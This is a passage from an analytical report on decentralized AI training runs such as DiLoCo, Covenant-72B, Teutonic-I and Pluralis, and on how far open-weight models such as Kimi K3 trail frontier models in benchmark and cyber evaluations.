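Nodes that work alone drift apart, and averaging their weights does not fully make up for this. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect by training models of different sizes with DiLoCo on up to eight nodes, using the same amount of data each time. The table gives the difference in prediction error (loss) from ordinary training:

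| Model size (weights) | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Using more nodes makes the result worse, but less so for larger models. With two nodes, the largest model in the table did slightly better than with ordinary training. Charles and colleagues then trained models of 4 and 10 billion weights to check their predictions, which held.

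A small difference in loss can correspond to a large amount of compute. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much for the same performance. If every further eightfold increase in nodes costs another factor of 1.5, the total for n nodes is

1.5^(log₈ n)

which for 10,000 nodes is 1.5^4.43, or about 6. Ten thousand participants would then need six times as much compute as one data centre to produce an equally good model.

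Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it could be far off in either direction because it extends a pattern seen between one and eight nodes to more than a thousand times as many. The starting figure also depends on model size. In ordinary training, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion weights took about 3.4 times as much compute and lowered the loss by 5.4 per cent. At that rate, the larger model's 1.1 per cent penalty would take roughly 1.3 times as much compute to make up, and the same extrapolation gives about 3 times as much for 10,000 nodes. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so their penalty might be smaller still.

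There are also reasons to expect a figure worse than 6. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 nodes to 64 used eight times as much data and compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was small and heavily trained, but the result suggests that extra nodes soon contribute very little. If 10,000 nodes shared a batch of 63 million tokens, each would get only 6,300 tokens per step, about ten pages of text, and would learn from a very noisy sample. Compression causes further losses, and nobody has tested all these methods together at such a scale.

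The penalty for spreading training across a moderate number of nodes looks manageable. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 nodes, and Epoch AI judges it about as capable as an ordinary model from the same period with similar training compute. The penalty depends on how many separate copies of the model there are, regardless of how many chips run each copy. Ten large data centres would therefore incur a much smaller penalty than 10,000 small participants with the same total number of chips.

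### The same methods inside large companies

A large company can often avoid the penalty by buying faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that would use 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The data centres would sit next to 23 existing gas-fired plants with spare capacity in the eastern half of the country, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect them. The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange complete gradients after every batch, without DiLoCo or compression.

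The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, and the run takes 100 days. Each batch can contain about 1.1 billion tokens, which leaves nearly five seconds between exchanges. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that communication adds at most 5 per cent to the training time. Light takes 24 milliseconds of that to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradient in the remaining time requires links of 6 million Gbps, which is 100 million times as fast as the home connection in the 5,000-year example.

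Epoch AI estimates that the whole network of such links would cost about $410 million. Building the data centres would cost around $90 billion, and the servers another $150 billion. Bandwidth is therefore a minor expense for a company that can afford the chips, while volunteers have to work within the limits of their existing connections.

Companies already train models this way over shorter distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. NVIDIA trained a model of 340 billion weights in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96 per cent of the speed it had achieved in one. Companies still prefer a single campus where they can get one, because a network between sites adds engineering work, permits and points of failure. They use several sites because one site often can't get enough electricity. Epoch AI notes that large new connections to the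 American grid can take more than four and a half years to process. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, these limits were driving clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres.

Hardware failures give companies another reason to make their machines less dependent on one another. If each chip fails about once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training each failure can stop all the other chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another. Each group sends fragments of its weights to a central synchroniser, which merges them once it has heard from a minimum number of groups (often just one) and has waited briefly for others if there is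 time. The synchroniser gives more influence to groups that have processed more text. A group that drops out can catch up later.

In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight such groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time. Ordinary training did so 58 per cent of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Both methods produced about equally good models at sizes of up to 9 billion weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbps, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

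A 12-billion-weight model is still far from the frontier. Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, expects such methods to supplement the huge sites that train the largest models rather than replace them. But Google would already gain from using its idle and older chips. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues quadrupled the number of groups for part of a run, as a company might when its chips are idle at night. The run finished in 62 per cent of the original time, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

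Low-communication training therefore works best with a handful of large sites under one owner, who can also choose the chips and the data they train on. Google runs every group of chips, as well as the synchroniser that holds the master copy of the weights and merges the updates. The company could add more sites without giving anyone else a say in the model. Control would spread only if independent owners contributed the machines and agreed on who may join, what the model learns and who receives the finished weights.

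## How far have training runs shared by many parties got?

Since late 2024, several projects have each brought independent owners of chips together to train one language model over the internet. The largest of these runs by published compute, Covenant-72B, used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If frontier runs have kept growing at their past rate, that is roughly a two-thousandth of the compute used for a frontier run in 2026. The resulting model was about as good as one that Meta released in 2023.

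### The first runs

Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, using up to 112 H100 chips contributed by participants it had approved in advance. In 2025 the startup Nous Research followed with Consilience, a model four times as large, and also admitted only approved participants. Lidin and colleagues later tested both models alongside their own Covenant-72B and several models trained in ordinary data centres. The compute figures below use the 6ND estimate.

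| Model | Training | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
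| Llama 2 70B | data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Consilience did no better than that, and INTELLECT-1 only slightly better. Meta's small Llama 2 7B scored 41.7 per cent with less than a third of Consilience's compute. The early runs showed that scattered computer owners could keep a long training run going, but not that they could produce a competitive model. Nous Research has since used the network that trained Consilience to post-train Hermes 4.3, which started from another developer's base model.

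### How Covenant-72B checked and paid strangers

The startup Covenant AI let anyone with the hardware join the training run for Covenant-72B, which it announced in March 2026. An open run has to give strangers a reason to contribute and handle those who send useless or harmful updates. Covenant AI built its run on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and rules, and Covenant AI ran Subnet 3.

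The scheme for scoring and paying participants, Gauntlet, comes from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, who first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. In every round, participants upload their compressed updates, and a program known as the validator decides which ones to use:

1. It runs quick checks on all participants, for example that their copies of the model match the shared one.
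2. For a sample of participants, it measures the shared model's loss on a small batch of text, applies one participant's update and measures again. The more the loss falls, the better the score.
3. It makes this comparison both on text it had assigned to the participant and on text it had not. An update that helps more with the unassigned text gets a negative score.
4. It combines the results with a ranking from earlier rounds and picks the best updates.
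5. Before averaging, it scales the updates to a similar size, so that no single one can dominate.

Suppose a participant's update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.494 on their assigned text and to 2.496 on other text. The improvement is larger on the assigned text (0.006 versus 0.004), as expected if the participant did the assigned work. An update copied from someone else would not show this advantage.

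At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 submitted updates in each round and the validator selected 16.9 of them. This surplus meant a replacement was usually ready when someone dropped out. The validator's checks are a sensible defence against laziness and crude sabotage, but they would probably miss an update that lowers the loss and also teaches the model something unwanted, such as a hidden response to a particular phrase, because they mainly measure the loss.

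Anyone could join, but few people could afford the eight B200 chips that a participant needed. Renting them cost about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B* by Cruz, whose company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival method. Participants also exchanged their updates through the storage service of a single company, Cloudflare.

Training Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $1.6 million, which is modest by the industry's standards. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so 17 of them needed around 5,500 rounds to get through 1.1 trillion. At 21 minutes per round, that takes about 81 days, and the estimate assumes each participant spent $50 an hour. The run shows that strangers can pool a moderate amount of compute, but a single startup could have rented the same number of chips.

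Covenant-72B slightly outperformed Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the training compute. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3), which measures how well a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B was trained mostly on a filtered web-text dataset released in 2024, after Meta had trained Llama 2, so better data may explain some of its efficiency.

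Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a model in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. He noted that it was trained on about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. Clark could imagine pooled training supplying many of the models that run on personal devices, while proprietary models continue to dominate in the cloud.

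### Who controls the network

Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the statement that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, published on 9 April. Three people jointly approve upgrades to Bittensor, and Dare wrote that Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders, effectively controlled all three votes. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, and selling tokens to pressure it.

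The next day, Steeves denied having any power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he had sold some of the subnets' tokens, but that this affected payments only in the way any other holder's sale would. He acknowledged that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts. He did not respond to the claim about upgrades.

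It is unclear from public statements who was right, but the undisputed facts show how much depended on a few people. Three of them approved changes to the network, and contributors' pay depended on a token that fell by 15 per cent within two hours of Dare's announcement. But the project continued after the departure. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), other participants restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from the published code. A government or company therefore could not count on stopping such a network by dealing only with its main developer.

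### Teutonic-I and the trillion-parameter plan

Steeves, known online as Const, relaunched Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and replaced its training method. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, from the Bittensor community site TAO Daily, quotes his reasons. He had written the original mechanism himself, but now thought it limited participants too much because it forced them all to use the same hardware.

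In the new version, participants do not exchange updates at all. They compete to improve one checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the procedure. A trainer downloads the current best checkpoint, the "king", trains it further with any method and data, and submits the result as a challenger. An evaluation program then runs both models on the same pieces of text, each 2,048 tokens long, and calculates the difference for each piece:

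improvement = king's loss − challenger's loss

A small average improvement could be luck, so the program draws 10,000 random samples from these differences, averages each sample, and uses the spread of the averages to find a cautious lower estimate of the true improvement. By default, the program sets this estimate so that there is about a one in a thousand chance that the true improvement is smaller. The challenger becomes king only if the estimate exceeds 0.0015.

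The competition ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, and challengers won 203 of its 2,163 duels. The organisers judged the 191st winning model to be the best, which suggests that the last dozen winners improved on the evaluation text without becoming better overall. That model has 8.6 billion weights, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but it averaged 62.3 across 11 tests, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B. It scored 75.3 on MMLU.

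The improvement is large, but it is hard to know what produced it. Dendrite Holdings does not name the 12 datasets that the competition used or report whether anyone checked them for test questions. Trainers could also use any data they liked, presumably including text written by stronger models. Some of Teutonic-I's ability may therefore come indirectly from the companies that decentralised training is supposed to replace.

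The competition also works more like a relay than a joint effort, because only the winner's training ends up in the model, and nine out of ten submissions lost. Every trainer has to be able to train the whole model alone, so adding trainers does not make a larger model possible. Training alone avoids the problem of slow connections but gives up the main advantage of pooling, where many small contributions add up to a large one.

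That limitation matters for the plan that Steeves announced in April: "We are going to train 1 Trillion." At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model fills two terabytes, and training takes several times as much memory, so only trainers with a substantial cluster could have competed. BlockEden.xyz reported that the run, about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B, would start in mid-to-late May, but the subnet instead began the Teutonic-I competition in June. The subnet's next model was to have about 110 billion weights and use 7.3 billion of them for each token. The starting checkpoint that greyAll published in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* still had random weights because nobody had begun pretraining. There is no public sign that the trillion-parameter run has taken place.

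### Training on home computers

Pluralis splits each model between machines so that no single participant's memory limits the model's size. Alexander Long of Pluralis described this plan to Fortune (2025). *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's largest test of the approach. The company trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Outsiders contributed 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards on internet connections. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. Despite this turnover, the system processed about 170,000 tokens per second, with 63 per cent of the efficiency of H100 chips in a data centre, and the loss stayed close to that of an ordinary training run.

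Two features made this possible. First, coordinating programs send work to whichever machines are available and give faster machines more of it. Second, a machine that joins late spends 400 steps receiving the current weights and another 100 training on real data before its own weights count in the average. Without this delay, new machines with outdated weights would set back the model's training.

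This is strong evidence that home computers can take part in pretraining, but the amount of compute was tiny. Avraham and colleagues report 4.2 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of hardware, which implies a total of about 40,000 trillion operations per second, or the peak speed of 41 H100 chips. An early snapshot of the run's live dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, showed Pluralis' own machines supplying 92 per cent of the compute. The other 8 per cent came from outsiders and equalled roughly two H100s. The outsiders' share may have grown later, since only 61 nodes were active at the time.

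Pluralis also kept the most important jobs for itself. Only its machines averaged the weights, because an unreliable contributor could have spoiled the result, and its software decided who could join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", but hope to remove the central parts. In September 2026 the company tested a new design that passes data directly between participants. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists that run's model as having 13 billion weights and being trained on 62.4 billion tokens, which comes to about a fifth of Pluralis-8B's compute.

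Macrocosmos has applied the same idea to a much larger model, Orion-100B, splitting its 100 billion weights into 16 parts across 48 rented A100 chips in five American data centres. The model trained about 65 per cent as fast as it would have on chips located together. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, training on 1.1 trillion tokens, as Covenant-72B did, would have taken almost four years.

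Splitting a model across participants makes it cheaper to take part, since one A100 costs only $1.25 an hour, but it does not yet make training cheaper overall. Cruz stresses that the 16 A100s for one copy of Orion-100B cost $20 an hour, compared with $50 for the eight B200s of a participant in Covenant-72B. But the eight B200s are about 3.6 times as fast by Nvidia's specifications, so each unit of computing costs more on the A100s.

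### When could pooled training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI compared the growth of pooled and frontier training. The largest pooled runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. However, the compute in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier compute was growing fivefold. If both trends continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year, so the time to close it is

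years = ln(gap) / ln(4)

Pooled runs would take five years to close a 1,000-fold gap. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. These estimates imply that pooled runs would catch up in late 2030 or the first half of 2031.

A year later, the gap is no smaller. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2026 probably used about 10^27, about 2,100 times as much. The formula again gives 5.5 years, now counted from the end of 2026, so the date moves to mid-2032. A threefold penalty for using many nodes would add another 0.8 years.

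Even this depends on growth of 20-fold a year, which recent runs do not support. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, pooled compute grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which only keeps pace with the frontier. No later run with published figures has been larger. Over the two years to December 2026, growth therefore drops to 2.8-fold a year, which widens the gap. The faster trend began with very small experiments in 2020, when a 20-fold increase cost little. A few runs are too few to establish a new trend, and one well-funded project could change it, but pooled training would now need such a project just to return to the path Epoch AI described.

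Epoch AI doubted that the growth would last, and looked at past examples to see how large such networks can become. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. In 100 days, a network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation but only 2 per cent of the compute used in a frontier run today. Bitcoin suggests that larger networks are possible. Its miners, who earn cryptocurrency for running specialised machines, own about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

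Epoch AI concluded from these examples that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for three to six years of growth at the current rate. That estimate seems too long, because at 20-fold annual growth a 3,000-fold increase takes only 2.7 years. At that rate, pooled training would reach the size of the whole Bitcoin network well before it caught up with the frontier.

Another Epoch AI figure also makes the gap look too small. Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Lidin and colleagues later published details that imply about a tenth of that speed. Twenty participants processed 236 million tokens in 20 minutes, which works out at 8.5 × 10^16 operations per second for a model of this size. At that speed, the network was about 3,500 times slower than the data centre. Only the lower speed fits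 Epoch AI's statement that a network could grow 30-fold before matching Folding@home.

Jake Brukhman, who founded CoinFund, a firm that invests in companies building decentralised training networks, is much more optimistic. In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), he argues that decentralised training has overcome one objection after another and is closing the gap about four times as fast as data centres are growing. The claim about speed comes from Epoch AI's trends, which the runs of 2026 did not follow. Brukhman also writes that "thousands" of chips trained the Pluralis model, but Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributed nodes. Nobody has yet answered the objection about scale, because a model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards.

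Brukhman's argument about electricity is stronger, since home computers are already connected to the grid, but the leading companies can ease their own power shortage by training across several sites. Brukhman also expects communities to train specialised models for fields such as biology, which need much less compute. That may well happen, but it would not make frontier training less centralised.

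How far shared training runs get depends mostly on who pays for them. Brukhman thinks that open models have no secure source of income, because they are expensive to train and free to copy, and that networks could solve this by giving contributors a share of the revenue. To make this possible, Pluralis has designed its system so that no participant ever holds all the weights, and it is working on ways to prevent anyone from collecting them. The network could then charge for use of the model.

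This would give contributors a better reason to join than goodwill or the price of a token. But customers would have to prefer the network's model to the free ones they can download, and the network would need a great deal of compute to train such a model. Until it had one to sell, it would need investors, much like any other AI company. A model that nobody can download would also lack much of the openness that attracts people to these projects.

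### One donor instead of many contributors

Marin, an open research project that started at Stanford University in 2024, began training a model in September 2026 with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of which are used for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports plans to train on 18 trillion tokens of text and finish pretraining on 1 December. The full run would use about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B but only about 1/400 as much as a frontier run. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated all the compute.

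Anyone can watch Marin's training run live, read its code and data recipe, and join the discussion. The team also published a forecast of the model's final performance, based on runs 300 times smaller, so that outsiders could check it. Marin is therefore far more useful to a researcher or regulator who wants to know how a model was made than Teutonic-I, which many independent people trained on undocumented data. But Marin does not spread control in the way Teutonic-I does. Open Athena, a non-profit organisation, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, and a single foundation decided to pay for the compute. Marin will need another donation to train a larger model.

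## How closely do freely downloadable models follow the frontier?

Several companies publish the weights of their strong models, so anyone can download a copy without having to train one. On 3 December 2026 the best of these open-weight models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the closed frontier. In the spring, US government testers had put the best Chinese model about eight months behind, but much of the difference between the two estimates comes from method.

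### Measuring the lag

Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each open model, Raschka looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

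Measuring the lag on the day a downloadable model launches therefore gives the lowest figure for that model. Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got four months. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

Another measure compares models' scores on the same day. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92 per cent as high as the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Such a percentage means little unless the scale has a natural zero, and Epoch AI's index, for example, has none. On that index, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126, which is 79 per cent of the 159 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026.

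A difference in points is more useful. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That suggests a much longer lag than four months. The four-month estimate is shorter partly because Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and treats an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

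Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The margin of error is several points, so K2.6 may well have caught up. If Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up only once its score was higher, the average lag would be six months. The same data can support a lag of four months, six months or more than eight.

### Public and private tests

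The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI treats models like students who sit the same exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

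P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

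The size of the gap varied greatly from test to test. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that the US agency selected tests to favour American models.

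The forum post *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly because open-model developers work harder at raising scores on public tests. Its staff also gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and analysing data. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Private tests are the better guide to how a model will cope with new problems.

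A test's age also affects how well it compares models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. On one of the mathematics contests in CAISI's set, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, which leaves almost no room to show a difference in ability.

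None of these estimates includes models that companies keep to themselves, so the distance to the best model in existence is probably greater.

### The open models of 2026

In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it was the first Chinese model to top a ranking of web-page coding based on human preferences. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39 per cent, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent. The lag therefore varies by task, which a single figure would not show.

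The gap was also wide in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one exercise, a model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

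Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, without training a new base model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4). These are the developer's own results on a public benchmark, and DeepSeek's example is a reason to discount them somewhat.

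But Kimi K3.1 Pro also did well in outside tests. In UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks, although neither model finished the hardest one. UK AISI concludes that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models has broadly held since July. Its earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

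Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was the best American open-weight model, with a score of 323 on Raschka's index. The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in December. The table lists the main estimates, including those for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Model | What the evaluator compared | Lag | Source |
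|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | general ability | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | short hacking tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | general ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3 | general ability, at release | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | general ability, at release | 64 days | Raschka |
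| Kimi K3.1 Pro | simulated network attacks | 4–5 months | UK AISI |
| Amazon Ergo | general ability, at release | 175 days | Raschka |

Freely downloadable models trail the frontier by roughly two to eight months, and the shortest lags are measured on the day a model launches. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. The general lag shows no clear sign of closing.

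### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences: more developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that better methods cut the requirement threefold every year. A large developer with that much compute can reach the capability now. A developer with a tenth of the compute must wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years. A developer with a hundredth must wait about 4.2 years.

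By the time a second developer can match a model that the first trained with 10^26 FLOP, the first can use the same amount of compute to train a model that would once have taken 10^27. The capability has spread, but the leader is still ten times ahead in effective compute. The leader also discovers any dangerous capability first. UK AISI therefore regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar models become freely available.

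The lag in months also depends on how fast budgets grow. If both developers in the example increase their compute fivefold a year, as frontier developers have, the lag is much shorter, at ln(10) / ln(3 × 5) years, or about ten months, even though the second developer still has a tenth of the leader's budget. On the same assumptions, a developer four months behind has about 2.5 times less effective compute than the leader, and one eight months behind has about 6 times less.

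Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how large the access effect has become. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used little more than a quarter of the compute of the original GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher. But better general methods do not seem to fully explain Kimi K2.5's efficiency. It also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and used an estimated 86 times as much compute. A threefold annual improvement in efficiency would account for less than a factor of two over that half year.

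The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both speculative, and xAI may have used its chips poorly. But Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated compute, so followers seem to have had some other help.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, may help developers of downloadable models keep up with the frontier. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. This is far cheaper than working out by trial and error how to make a model reason or write code well, and a customer account gives the developer all the access to the stronger model it needs.

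*On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* calls distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story" behind Kimi K3, but nowhere near all of it. A preliminary estimate put Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and the essay argues that one might have expected any Kimi model with 2.8 trillion weights to perform similarly in practice. This is informed opinion, not proof, because outsiders cannot see Moonshot's training data.

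Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can copy only what the stronger model gives customers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. That would make sense, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off, while ordinary customers get versions with safeguards on. A competitor who collected answers from those versions would find few working exploits among them.

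Leading companies can partly control how closely others follow by making their models harder to distil. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. The rule is aimed at misuse, but it also makes those models harder to distil. A company can go further by showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of similar requests, or keeping its best model for internal use. These measures also deprive honest customers of information or access.

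Distillation also makes competitors dependent on frontier models. If the frontier companies stopped selling access to new models, competitors would have to do more of the expensive research themselves, and the lag would probably grow.

### A few publishers

*Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. Amazon, Mistral and a few others also develop strong models, so development is less concentrated than the race between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. Still, the total is perhaps a dozen companies, and only three or four of them make the best open models.

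Some companies that used to publish their models' weights now keep some newer models closed. Meta was once the best-known publisher of open models, but it released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, released less than two weeks later, scored under 152. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap between the best open and closed models would have shrunk that day to less than 3 points. Alibaba also sells some models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its API, although it published the weights of earlier ones.

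A company can also choose to release a weaker model than its best, or to delay a release. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, which scored nine points higher. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

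If every publisher stopped releasing models, people could keep using the copies they already had, but those copies would fall further behind the frontier each month. Owners with enough chips and skill could slow this by post-training the models further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

Open weights have a greater effect on who runs the models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a model-hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Customers who dislike one host's prices or rules can switch to another host and keep using the same open model.

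### What the weights do not provide

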